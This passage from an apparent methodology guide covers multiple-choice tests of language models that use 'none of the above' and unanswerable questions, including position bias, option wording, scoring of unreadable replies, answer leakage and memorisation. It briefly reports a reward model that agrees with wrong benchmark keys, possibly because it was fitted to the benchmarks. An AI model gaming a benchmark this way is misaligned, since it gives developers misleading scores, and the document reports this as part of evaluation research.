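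Suppose the original item has a = 1.2 and b = 0. If adding NOTA raises b to 0.6 and leaves a alone, the item becomes harder for everyone, and a person of average ability now succeeds 33% of the time instead of 50%. If NOTA instead lowers a to 0.5 and leaves b alone, the effect depends on ability:

| Ability (θ) | Original item | With NOTA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 23% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
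| 1 | 77% | 62% |

In a group whose abilities are spread evenly around 0, weak students' gains cancel out strong students' losses, so p is the same for both versions. Comparing average difficulty, the usual method in exam research on NOTA, would find no effect. The James Madison dissertation avoided this problem in part by controlling for ability.

Matching people on the unchanged items matters because a total score that includes the NOTA items partly measures how people respond to NOTA, so matching on that total would hide some of the effect. The method also has the same weakness as right-or-wrong curves, so a tester should still plot the individual options to check for a dip like the one in the gold example.

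### Matched pairs and a second ability

People and language models can take both versions of an item, which gives the tester a matched pair of answers for each test-taker. But item response models assume that answers to different items are independent once ability is known, and the answers in a pair are not. A strong chemistry student who has forgotten gold's symbol is likely to miss the item when Au is an option and to struggle when it is missing. A habit of choosing "none of the above" has the opposite effect, because it helps when the correct answer is missing and hurts when it is present.

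Treating the two halves of a pair as independent items makes the ability estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose the answers within each pair still correlate at 0.5 after taking ability into account. The 100 items in fifty pairs then measure ability about as precisely as 67 independent items. The same correlation makes comparisons between the halves more precise, cutting the error variance of the difference by half, because what a person knows about a topic such as gold affects both answers.

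One solution is to treat each pair as a single item with four outcomes: both halves right, only the sound half right, only the invalid half right, or neither right. Bock's model can then give each outcome its own slope and intercept. Miyai and colleagues use a simpler measure called dual accuracy. Like the paired count in *RPCBench*, it gives credit only when both halves are right and merges the other three outcomes.

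A single ability may also be too few. Two students who know the same amount of chemistry may differ in how well they notice that an answer is missing. A model with two abilities can represent this:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − g)))

where θ₁ is knowledge of the subject, θ₂ is the tendency or ability that sets rejection apart, and g sets the difficulty. The extra dimension is justified if people with equal knowledge differ consistently across many invalid items, the difference remains after allowing for matched pairs, and the larger model predicts answers that the tester held back from the fitting.

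Even if a model with two abilities fits well, the second ability, θ₂, may be only a readiness to choose "none of the above" (NOTA). In that case, an item's discrimination on θ₂, written a₂, will be positive when NOTA is the correct answer and negative when it is a distractor. If θ₂ is instead skill at telling these two kinds of item apart, a₂ will be positive for both. A test in which NOTA is always the correct answer can't distinguish the two explanations.

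Miyai's team say their benchmark reveals a new dimension of performance. When they offered "none of the above" (NOTA) as an option, accuracy on ordinary questions was only weakly related to accuracy on unsolvable ones. However, they tested just seven models, and one of them seems to have a habit of avoiding NOTA. On the questions used for the missing-answer test, LLaVA-NeXT-34B had the highest ordinary accuracy, 84.3%, but its dual accuracy fell from 53.2% when the prompt did not mention rejection to 29.9% when the list included NOTA. The researchers suspect that NOTA was never the right answer in the model's training data. Under the other two prompts, ordinary accuracy and accuracy on unsolvable questions were closely related, which gives little support to the idea of a separate ability.

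### Language models as test-takers

Item response theory was developed for tests with many people and few items. Tests of language models may have tens of thousands of items and only dozens of test-takers, many of which share training data or descend from the same earlier model. Related models tend to make the same mistakes, so they provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

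Testers cannot simply use human data to judge distractors for models. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found that models' answer choices closely resemble one another but differ greatly from people's. A distractor that works in a classroom may therefore fail on every model, so testers need separate statistics for people and models.

High scores also make items less informative. In the two-parameter model, the information an item provides about a person's ability is a²P(1 − P). An item that a model gets right 98% of the time provides about a thirteenth as much information as one it gets right half the time. Most of the models in Kim and Jung's study scored above 95% before answer removal, so the original questions could barely separate them. After removal, their scores ranged much more widely, which makes the altered items more informative,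 provided they measure the intended ability.

Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, applied Bock's model to 189 language models and 31,554 multiple-choice questions to get more information from each item. They used the probabilities that each language model assigned to all the options, without any written reasoning. In one question whose answer was the Sun, Saturn attracted models with partial knowledge. On average, knowing which distractor a model preferred roughly doubled the information about its ability, which would reduce the standard error by about 30%.

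These gains required changes to Bock's model. The original version's ability estimates agreed less well with human preferences among models (a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.83) than plain accuracy did (0.87). Fei's team raised the correlation to 0.92 by adding terms for how sharply each model concentrates its probabilities, which list positions it favours, and how it chooses when an item is too hard for it. The last of these terms resembles Thissen and Steinberg's hidden group, but it describes a model's choices by position. If NOTA always comes last, a tendency to choose NOTA is therefore easy to confuse with a tendency to choose whichever option comes last.

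### Finding faulty keys

Item response models can also identify questions whose key is wrong. Stronger models should agree with a correct key more often than weaker models do, and with a wrong key less often. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied this test to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Some of the items are ordinary multiple-choice questions, and others ask which of several replies to a user is best.

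For each item they fitted the four-parameter curve twice, once with the ceiling d fixed at 1 and once at 0. With a ceiling of 0, the curve falls towards zero as ability rises. The falling curve fitted better for 874 items. Excluding items with no clear best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had a wrong key. GPT-5.4 judged the items from other models' arguments, and the researchers checked the most suspicious ones by hand.

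One item requires choosing the better of two replies to "Why can brown rice not speak correct English?" The keyed reply contains a made-up expression from hip-hop culture for people who act too cool to speak standard English. The other reply correctly identifies the question as nonsensical. The error probably arose because the benchmark's builders keyed the helpful reply to harmless questions that merely sound alarming, and treated a refusal as overcautious. That rule works only if the question has an answer, so a correct rejection of the premise was counted as a needless refusal.

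A similar item asks why white clouds should not be allowed near schools. The keyed reply discusses school safety, and the other explains that white clouds are harmless. Every generative model preferred the explanation, so the item contained no information about their relative ability, and Land and Bikel removed it before fitting the curves. A tester who relied only on the curves would have missed the item, which Land and Bikel found by separately reading the 27 items on which every generative model disagreed with the key.

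The audit also found an accidental case of answer removal. Marin and Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the question asks how many they eat in 30 days. The answer is 240, but the key is 150 and 240 is not among the options. There is no NOTA option, so a model that calculates correctly cannot get the mark.

A model can also learn to agree with faulty keys. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which scores replies so that developers can train other models, agreed with 78% of the wrong keys the audit detected, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or its developers optimised it for them. On the brown rice item, a model that agrees with the key gives the invented answer a higher score.

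The method needs a varied set of models. With all 114 models, 98% of the 100 most suspicious items had a wrong key, compared with 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven. The method can also flag sound items, including six from GPQA, whose questions experts had checked. On these, weaker models seemed to guess while stronger ones agreed on a plausible distractor.

A NOTA-keyed item could easily produce the same pattern. If weak models guess and strong ones choose the option nearest to the missing answer, agreement with NOTA falls as ability rises, even though NOTA is correct. Land and Bikel recommend reviewing flagged items instead of relabelling them automatically. Review matters even more for a test of rejection, because automatic deletion could remove the items on which strong models fail.

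## Position, wording and answer format

Ordinary options vary in position, letter and text from item to item. "None of the above" (NOTA) always has the same wording and usually comes last, which makes it option D throughout a four-option test. If test-takers tend to favour or avoid D, the last position or the phrase itself, that tendency affects every item and can be mistaken for skill, or a lack of skill, at recognising that no option is correct.

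Suppose a student knows every answer but avoids option D one time in five when it is correct. On an ordinary test with correct answers spread evenly over four positions, she loses 5% of the marks. On a test where "none of the above" is always option D and always correct, she loses 20%. She then appears reluctant to reject the other options, when she is only avoiding position D.

### Position and label preferences in models

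Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported in 2023 that reordering the options produced performance gaps of about 13% to 85%, which they attributed to models being undecided between their top choices. Zheng and colleagues found at about the same time that models favoured particular letters. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) summarises both findings and adds newer ones, described below.

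Later work shows that the preferences differ between models, so no single correction can suit all of them. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, Llama and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to choose the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards the third. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided D, whereas the system in *PageRecall* (2026) chose D for 22 of 50 questions.

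A preference for D may be a preference for the letter or for the last position. Reordering the options under fixed letters can't separate the two, so a tester also has to change the letters while keeping the options in place. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal questions, concludes that the bias on its items came mainly from position and only secondarily from the letters.

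Models may learn from their training data to avoid option D. In the training set of MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions, the correct answer is A in 29.3% of questions and D in 21.3%. Tests written by language models may reinforce this habit, since *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that nearly all the models it studied placed the correct answer at D too rarely.

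For recent models, though, the average effect of position can be small. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, gave 11 models several versions of the same medical questions. One version always put the right option at D, one removed the option letters, one used Roman numerals, and one replaced the right option with "None of the provided options". The table gives accuracy averaged over three sets of questions.

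| Model | Standard | Key always at D | No letters | Roman numerals | NOTA replaces the key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | 90.1% | 89.3% | 80.8% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 88.3% | 86.0% | 89.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.1% | 86.4% | 83.6% | 81.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.4% | 83.9% | 81.1% | 83.0% | 42.0% |

Moving the key to D changed these scores by at most 1.5 points, but replacing it with NOTA lowered them by 24 to 40. NOTA replaced the key wherever it stood, so it appeared under all four letters, and a bias against D can't explain the drop. GPT-5-mini's low score in the Roman-numeral format is puzzling, because Cocchieri and colleagues describe that format as often the most stable. They did not test NOTA as a distractor or analyse its position.

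GPT-5-mini answered 58.0% of questions correctly in every version, including an open-ended one. When the "none of the above" (NOTA) version is left out, Llama 3.3 70B overtakes GPT-OSS-20B on this measure, and Gemini 2.5 Flash overtakes GPT-OSS-120B. A single reliability score therefore mixes sensitivity to layout with the ability to recognise that none of the listed answers is correct.

An average can also stay stable while many individual answers change. When *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) shuffled the options in 20-option questions, 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's changed. The researchers then shuffled only the options that the models gave almost no probability when scoring each option separately, leaving the rest in place. This still changed 15.3% of Qwen's answers and 6.0% of Gemma's. A tester who moves NOTA should therefore control the order of the other options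 too.

Training may reduce the effect of answer position. *Maya a1* (2026) describes a model that selects an option without generating text. Its accuracy was 77.1% when the correct option came first and 67.0% when it came last. After training with shuffled options, its accuracy was 85.3% and 86.9%, respectively.

### Moving "none of the above" itself

There is little direct evidence on where to put "none of the above" (NOTA). *When No Answer Is Correct* tested it in all four positions with one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on video questions from which the researchers had removed the right option. The model chose NOTA 18.2% of the time at A, 27.6% at B, 29.6% at C and 24.0% at D. Position mattered, but the model failed on most questions in every position.

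One check from *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* is to add up the rates at which a model chooses NOTA in each of the four positions. A model that ignored the options' content would choose NOTA in each position as often as it chooses that position in general, so the rates would add up to 100%. Qwen3-VL's rates add up to 99.4%, but the odds that it chose NOTA were about five times as high on questions it had originally answered correctly, so it was not choosing blindly. A sum far from 100% therefore shows that content matters, but the check cannot show that content is irrelevant.

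In the main experiment, which also put NOTA last but kept the other options in their original order, the same model chose it 17.4% of the time. If both figures come from the same benchmark, as the four options suggest, shuffling the other options raised the rate by more than six points.

Han changed the position of a similar option, "unknown", in a Korean test of social bias. Each question had three options, and the accompanying text did not settle the answer, so "unknown" was correct. One model answered 1,402 questions with the options in all three rotations. It chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when that option was listed first, 95.4% when second and 95.2% when third. On 7.8% of the questions, it switched between "unknown" and a substantive answer when only the positions changed.

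Small score changes caused by the order of the options can decide whether a model passes a test. Han set a pass mark of 93% in advance and tried ten equally defensible ways of rotating the options over 8,139 questions. The model's rates ranged from 92.60% to 93.16%, so it failed under eight rotations and passed under two.

### What the option and the prompt say

Tam and colleagues gave three models NOTA-keyed items with four wordings of the NOTA option. The table shows the share each model got right.

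| Wording | Llama 8B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Answer not found" | 0.134 | 0.224 | 0.376 |
| "No valid options" | 0.216 | 0.339 | 0.411 |
| "None of the options given is correct" | 0.256 | 0.358 | 0.494 |
| "None of the above" | 0.323 | 0.317 | 0.476 |

GPT-4o-mini's score varied by almost 12 points, more than the gap between it and Claude 3.5 Haiku in the main experiment. Tam and colleagues say the ranking of the models barely changed. GPT-4o-mini came first every time, but Llama beat Gemini only with "None of the above".

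The wordings also differ in meaning. "Answer not found" could describe an unsuccessful search, which is closer to "I don't know". Read strictly, "No valid options" and "None of the options given is correct" contradict themselves, because if either is the right choice, one of the options is correct. It is unknown whether these differences influenced the models. The comparison had no control items, so the better wordings may only have made models more likely to choose NOTA.

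The instructions can matter even more than the option's wording. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models simple sums with two wrong options, such as 0 + 0 with the options 1 and 4. They asked for only A or B. In the easy condition, they added that the answer might not be among the options. In the medium (or standard) condition, they gave no hint, and in the hard condition, they told the model to pick one of the two regardless. They counted a reply as correct if it said that neither option was right or gave the true sum. In the control, one of the two options was right.

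| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.3% | 64.5% | 57.3% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100.0% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| o1-mini | 39.0% | 41.8% | 18.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

These models are old, but Claude's result is still a useful warning, because one sentence took its score from almost complete failure to almost complete success on sums it could plainly do. Kim and Jung saw a smaller effect in the same direction with newer models. In the medium condition, a model could reject both options only by disobeying the instruction to reply with just A or B, so a low score may show obedience. In the hard condition, choosing an option is arguably what the user asked for.

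Llama scored much better in the hard condition than in the medium one, which doesn't fit a simple account of obedience. Its score also depended heavily on phrasing. It averaged 80.2% over six versions of the "only A or B" instruction, against 42.5% for the original. Qwen2-Math-7B did worse over the six versions, averaging 82.3% against 98.0% for the original. Góral and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options, which deals with position, but they give one control score per model instead of one per condition, so the results can't show whether the hint also caused false alarms.

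A tester must also decide whether to list "none of the above" (NOTA) as an option or only permit it in the instructions. On one video benchmark in *When No Answer Is Correct*, eight of 11 models rejected the other answers more often when NOTA was listed. MiMo-VL rejected them on 40.9% of questions when NOTA was listed and 8.8% when only the instructions allowed it, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did so less often when NOTA was listed (33.9%) than when only the instructions allowed it (43.6%). When NOTA was neither listed nor mentioned in the instructions, no model rejected the answers on more than 2.4% of questions.

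NOTA can also take on another meaning if test-takers may write their own answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) offered NOTA in policy scenarios with no right answer and let models write what they would recommend instead. Models chose it in 40 of 136 responses, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. In that format, NOTA often meant that the options were too limited rather than all wrong.

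### A counterbalanced design for one question

A counterbalanced design puts each option in every position equally often, but "none of the above" only works in the last position. If a question asks for the chemical symbol for gold and the options are Fe, "none of the above", Au and Ag, the item has two right answers, because Au is correct and the second option is also true, since only Fe is above it. Using "none of the others" instead avoids this.

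| Version | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cu | Ag | Fe | None of the above |
| 2 | Cu | Ag | Fe | None of the others |
| 3 | None of the others | Cu | Ag | Fe |
| 4 | Fe | None of the others | Cu | Ag |
| 5 | Ag | Fe | None of the others | Cu |

Versions 1 and 2 differ only in wording. Versions 2 to 5 have the same wording, and across them each option appears in every position. For the controls, the tester replaces Cu with Au in each version, which gives ten versions in all. Other questions should start from a different order, so that the most tempting distractor doesn't always follow NOTA.

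A model can answer all ten versions in separate conversations. Students would remember the question, so each student should see only one version, with the versions rotated across students and questions. Counterbalancing removes the advantage of favouring a particular position, but test-takers can still benefit when an option's content gives the answer away.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions built this way, with the invented results below. The position effect is the hit rate at one position minus 55%, the average hit rate over all four positions.

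| NOTA option | Hit rate (H) | False-alarm rate (F) | Position effect | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Others" at A | 52% | 7% | −3 points | 1.53 | 0.71 |
| "Others" at B | 60% | 10% | +5 points | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| "Others" at C | 62% | 10% | +7 points | 1.59 | 0.49 |
| "Others" at D | 46% | 5% | −9 points | 1.54 | 0.87 |
| "Above" at D | 56% | 8% | – | 1.56 | 0.63 |

The hit rate varies by 16 points with position, but d′ hardly changes. The model is about equally good at telling the two kinds of item apart at every position, but chooses NOTA less often when it comes last. The wording effect, measured from the two rows for D, is 10 points on the hit rate and 3 on the false-alarm rate, so it is also mostly a change in bias. Without the controls, a tester could easily have concluded that the model detects missing answers better when NOTA is at C. The four hit rates for "others"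 add up to 220% and the false-alarm rates to 32%, so the model is clearly not choosing blindly.

To judge whether the gap between C and D could be chance, the tester should compare the same questions in both places. If the model rejected x questions only with NOTA at C and y only with NOTA at D, the difference is (x − y)/n and its standard error is

√(x + y − (x − y)²/n)/n

With x = 40, y = 8 and n = 200, the difference is 16 points and its standard error is 3.3 points. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would give a standard error of 4.9 points.

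Finding no significant difference does not show that position is harmless. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which shuffles the options of a law-school admission test, therefore adds an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than 2 points. With answers changing as often as in the example, such a test would need about 1,600 questions even if the measured difference were zero.

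### Replies that the program cannot read

Dropping replies that were cut off or that the scoring program can't read distorts the results unless those replies would have contained the same mix of answers as the rest, which is unlikely in a test of rejection. A model that writes "the answer is 3, which is not listed" without the required label has rejected the options, so dropping its reply can make the rejection rate too low. A model that keeps searching for a missing answer until it reaches its output limit has not rejected anything, so dropping its reply can make the rate too high.

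Kim and Jung's data suggest that removing the answer can cause truncation. The share of Qwen3-8B's replies that never finished rose from 5.6% on the original questions to 21.4% after removal. If a fraction e of replies is usable and a fraction r of those are rejections, the true rejection rate lies between er and er + (1 − e).

| Model | Usable replies | Reported rejection rate | Possible range |
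| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 99.9% | 90.1% | 90.0% to 90.1% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 88.4% | 88.0% to 88.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.1% | 79.3% | 76.2% to 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.9% | 89.0% | 68.4% to 91.5% |

The missing replies can't change the order of the first three models, so only Qwen's rank is in doubt.

Kim and Jung also scored the two halves of their test differently. They counted a finished reply without a readable label as wrong on the original questions, but excluded such replies on the questions with the answer removed. GPT-4.1-nano gave many of these replies to the original questions, where its accuracy was 78.1%. Excluding them would have raised that figure to about 89%.

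A stricter scoring program can make a model look better at rejecting questions that have no valid answer. When Kim and Jung required the exact answer format, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy on the original questions fell to 47.0%, while its rejection rate on questions it had always solved rose from 54.5% to 65.3%. The stricter rule changed which questions counted as always solved and which replies counted.

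Errors in reading replies can also look like a position effect. Han's program at first recorded answers such as "AB" as a choice of the first option. Of 148 replies the program had excluded for one model, Han found that 42 contained a choice. Retraining the model with different random seeds raised the share of unreadable replies from 1.8% to 7.2% and 9.3%, so the amount of data lost can differ even between versions of the same model.

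A high rejection rate can be suspect too. In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Qwen2.5-Omni rejected 61.7% of the video questions when the instructions allowed it, far more than any other model. Most of its replies continued with invented user questions or endless repetition, so the researchers doubt that it was recognising missing answers.

For each version of an item, a tester should report how many replies rejected the options, chose one, finished without a readable answer or were cut off. The main rate should include all replies in its denominator and appear beside the range of values it could take. Before finalising these figures, the tester can rerun truncated replies with a higher length limit and have people review the unreadable ones, applying the same rules to the controls. A clear rejection in words should count even if the label is missing, and the tester should report format errors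 separately.

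## Clues that give the answer away

Shuffling the options doesn't hide the answer if the same option is always correct. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) contains 700 questions with false premises. One asks which Iranian wrestler won gold in the 125 kg freestyle class at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. Those were the 2016 Games, and no Iranian won that class. Each question has three distractors and the option "I do not know", which appears in a random position so that models can't exploit a preference for one position. But "I do not know" is the correct answer to all 700 questions, so a program that searches for those four words would score 100%.

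This is an extreme case of leakage, which here means any feature that predicts whether a valid answer exists without the test-taker having to check. Adding control questions that have valid answers would remove this clue, but other kinds could remain.

| Kind of leakage | Example | How a test-taker can exploit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary and topic | Most of the unanswerable questions are philosophical | Reject anything philosophical |
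| Patterns among the options | The cannula sizes 18, 22 and 24 remain after the tester deletes 20 | Notice the gap in the series |
| Traces of editing | Writers often make a question unanswerable by adding "never" | Reject questions that contain "never" |
| Memory of the original item | The gold question is public, with Au as its key | Notice that Au has gone |

### Vocabulary and topic

Wagner measured how well questions in two datasets can be classified from their words alone. SelfAware takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, and they differ in subject and style. In *CREPE* (2022), which Wagner also used in the experiment on telling models to check premises, the questions with and without false premises are all real questions from the same Reddit forum. A simple classifier given only which words occurred in each question separated the two classes with an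 AUROC of 0.87 on SelfAware and 0.59 on CREPE.

If the assumptions behind d′ hold, a test-taker who relied on these words and had no response bias would reject 79% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions and only 21% of the answerable ones. On CREPE, the same strategy would reject 56% of the questions with false premises and 44% of those without, which is little better than chance.

Other methods that look impressive on SelfAware also do much worse on CREPE. The table gives AUROCs from Wagner.

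| Method | SelfAware | CREPE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words in the question | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Classifier trained on a model's internal states (five models) | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Asking Gemma 2 2B whether it can answer correctly | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Asking Llama 3.1 8B whether it can answer correctly | 0.81 | 0.63 |

A score of 0.98 on SelfAware therefore can't show by itself that a model represents whether a question has an answer, because the classifier may be detecting the question's topic instead. The 0.11 gap between 0.98 and 0.87 isn't a safe measure of real recognition either, because a better text classifier might score well above 0.87 without checking whether the question has an answer.

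Vocabulary probably doesn't explain the whole drop between the two datasets. CREPE is also harder, because many of its false premises, such as the assumption that power plants store current, require some scientific knowledge to spot. Some of the internal signal also seems to go beyond vocabulary. Classifiers trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, higher than the 0.59 achievable from CREPE's own words. Wagner also asked Gemma ordinary factual questions about real and invented countries. A classifier trained on SelfAware separated the two groups with a score of 0.76, although the questions about invented countries shared no vocabulary with SelfAware's unanswerable questions. However, an invented name is itself a clue, since a model can reject a country because its name is unfamiliar.

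Dates can also give the answer away. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) considers a benchmark that combines easy questions about the period covered by a model's training data with questions about later events. A classifier that appears to predict whether the model will answer correctly may only be detecting that a question mentions 2025. The study adds obscure questions about the earlier period, which the model also gets wrong, so that an early date no longer implies a correct answer. It also trains a second classifier on the prompt's year, subject, length and keywords, and treats a classifier of the model's internal states as evidence only to the extent that it outperforms the second classifier by more than chance variation.

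### Patterns among the options

A partial-input baseline is the score of a system that sees only part of each item. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models the options of multiple-choice questions without the stems. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the models scored higher than they would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. Llama 2 70B did best on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where it chose the right answer from four options 58.5% of the time. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a model wrote its distractors, so the two may differ in style.

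A model that scores well without the stem may be inferring the question from the options rather than relying on their style. Balepur and colleagues also asked models to guess the missing question from the options and then answer it. They examined 43 cases in which Llama guessed a question that one of the options could answer and then chose the correct option. In 42% of these, the guessed question meant the same as the original.

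Training can make a model better at picking the correct answer from the options alone. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B to do this without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where guessing gives 10%. Without the training, it scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4 Turbo had written the additional wrong options in MMLU-Pro. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model which sees the whole question doesn't necessarily use such shortcuts.

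These baselines measure whether the options reveal which one is the key, but a test of rejection needs a baseline for whether they reveal that the key is missing. If a person wrote the key and a model wrote the distractors, deleting the key leaves a list written entirely by the model, and a test-taker could learn to choose "none of the above" (NOTA) whenever no option looks human-written. To check for this, the tester should see whether a classifier trained on both kinds of list, without the stems, can tell intact lists from altered ones.

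### What went wrong with TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions, and the right answer often rejects what the question suggests. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, reports that two simple rules could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy on its multiple-choice version with the questions hidden. The first eliminates any option that implies another. For example, if two options say the same thing in different words, neither can be the only right answer. The second picks the odd one out. A language model applying these rules answered about two thirds of the questions correctly, still far above guessing.

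*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* explains that the benchmark's creators originally intended it for free-text answers. They wrote many of the reference answers as paraphrases of one another so that graders could recognise different wordings. Their multiple-choice scoring compared the probabilities a model gave to each answer, but other testers began showing all the answers together, which made the paraphrases visible. The creators then released a version with one right and one wrong answer per question.

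That version stops both rules from working, but its answers still contain clues. Chandak's classifier scored 83% on it without seeing the questions. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) used a much simpler classifier with six features of the answer's text, including length, hedging and negations. It classified 68.9% of the answers correctly as true or false (AUROC 0.715). Without the negation features, the AUROC fell to 0.592.

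According to the *Judging by the Cover* project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. A test-taker who picks the answer that opens with a negation, and guesses when both or neither do, would be right 59.5% of the time, which is the 50% expected from guessing plus half of the 19-point difference. Test-takers can therefore gain marks by habitually denying whatever the question suggests, even though the test is meant to measure knowledge of the truth.

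### Traces of editing

People who write unanswerable questions tend to use the same few tricks. To avoid the obvious clues in automatically generated questions, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, had crowdworkers write over 50,000 unanswerable questions for SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. The questions had to look like ones the accompanying passage could answer. About a third of the training questions are unanswerable, but *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) found that the share is 85% among those containing "n't" and 89% among those containing "never".

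This clue can make a model appear to understand more than it does. The researchers inserted a negation into every test question, turning "Who was the Norse leader" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader", and measured how closely the models' answers still matched the original ones. For the model trained on SQuAD 2.0, the overlap fell from 75.6 to 2.0 on a scale of 100. For a model trained on Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, it fell only from 73.5 to 68.9. The first model had probably just learned to reject questions that contain negations, without understanding them.

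Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, tried to prevent such clues with matched pairs. Their dataset, FalseQA, contains 2,365 questions with false premises, and annotators edited each one as little as possible to create a matching question with a true premise. The false-premise questions average 10.6 tokens and the true-premise ones 10.4, so length is little help in telling them apart.

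Some pairs of unsound and sound questions are much more closely matched than others. In one pair, the unsound question asks for software developed by Edison, and the sound one asks for software developed by Bill Gates. In another, the unsound question asks where "the tennis match was launched in the 1200s", and the sound one asks where the French Open took place in 2021. The event, verb and date all differ in the second pair, and a classifier could learn from such dates that questions about recent years are usually sound.

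### Memory of the original item

A public item can make a model seem better or worse than it is at recognising that no valid answer exists. Memory can help the model reject the item without reasoning, or lead it to choose a wrong option it would otherwise have rejected.

| What the model remembers | On the sound item | On the invalid version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The text of the key, "Au" | Chooses Au | Sees that Au is missing and rejects |
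| The letter of the key, D | Chooses D | Chooses D, which is right only if NOTA has taken Au's place |
| The year of Einstein's only Nobel Prize | Gives that year | Gives the same year for his "second" prize |
| That the invalid version is a trick | May wrongly reject | Rejects |

The second row shows a problem with putting NOTA in the key's original position. A model that remembers only that the answer was "D" still gets the mark if NOTA takes over that letter, although Sánchez Salido and colleagues say that their method completely separates the correct answer from anything the model has seen. Moving NOTA to another position prevents this, but the remembered letter then leads the model to a distractor.

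These effects can cancel out. Suppose a model would reject 50 of 100 invalid items by checking them. Memorised answer keys could lead it to reject ten more, while memorised answers to similar questions could lead it to accept ten that it would have rejected. It would still score 50%, so an unchanged score doesn't show that memorisation had no effect.

Balepur's team tested whether models had memorised the letter of the right answer. They gave models the question with four copies of the right answer, with four blank options or with no options, and asked for a letter. Only a model that had seen the item could do better than always choosing the most common letter, and the four models did so only once, by a small margin. The test is easy to repeat with newer models, but it would not detect a model that remembers the answer's text but not its letter.

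Familiarity with trick questions in general is harder to detect. Shafiei and colleagues write that recent models easily handle questions like those in FalseQA. Hu and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT already answered such questions well, and noted that its training data might include them. A model that has learned to recognise this style of question may reject "How many eyes does the sun have?" because it sounds like a test, yet be no better at noticing a false premise in an ordinary request.

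The best protection is to write new items and keep them private, as with the Spanish entrance-exam questions that Sánchez Salido's team compared with MMLU. The tester should test both the sound and the invalid version of each new item and compare the hit and false-alarm rates with those on similar public items. If the hit rate is higher on the public items but the false-alarm rate is the same, the model may be relying on remembered answer keys. If both rates are higher, it may have learned that questions of this kind are tricks.

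### One matched pair, three baselines

Consider these two questions, each with the options 1905, 1911, 1915 and "The question has no valid answer":

- In which year did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize?
- In which year did Albert Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?

The first is sound, and its key is 1911. The second has a false premise.

An options-only baseline sees the same list twice. It has to treat both questions alike, so it gets exactly one of them right.

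A vocabulary baseline can see that the names and pronouns differ. One pair can't teach it anything, but across a whole dataset, writers may keep choosing Einstein or Edison when they invent a false achievement. To remove this clue, the tester can add a second pair that reverses the roles of the two names:

- In which year did Albert Einstein publish his general theory of relativity?
- In which year did Marie Curie publish her general theory of relativity?

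Now the Einstein question is sound and the Curie question is not. Together, the two sound questions contain exactly the same words as the two invalid ones. A classifier that adds up a fixed weight for each word must therefore give the two pairs the same total score. Whichever pair contains the highest-scoring question must also contain the lowest-scoring one, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

A baseline can check for length and edit traces by counting features such as words, letters, negations and spelling mistakes. Both Nobel questions have 11 words, but Einstein's full name is four letters longer than Curie's. The second pair also reverses this difference. Clumsy edits could still give one version away, so the same person should write all four questions and then check their grammar.

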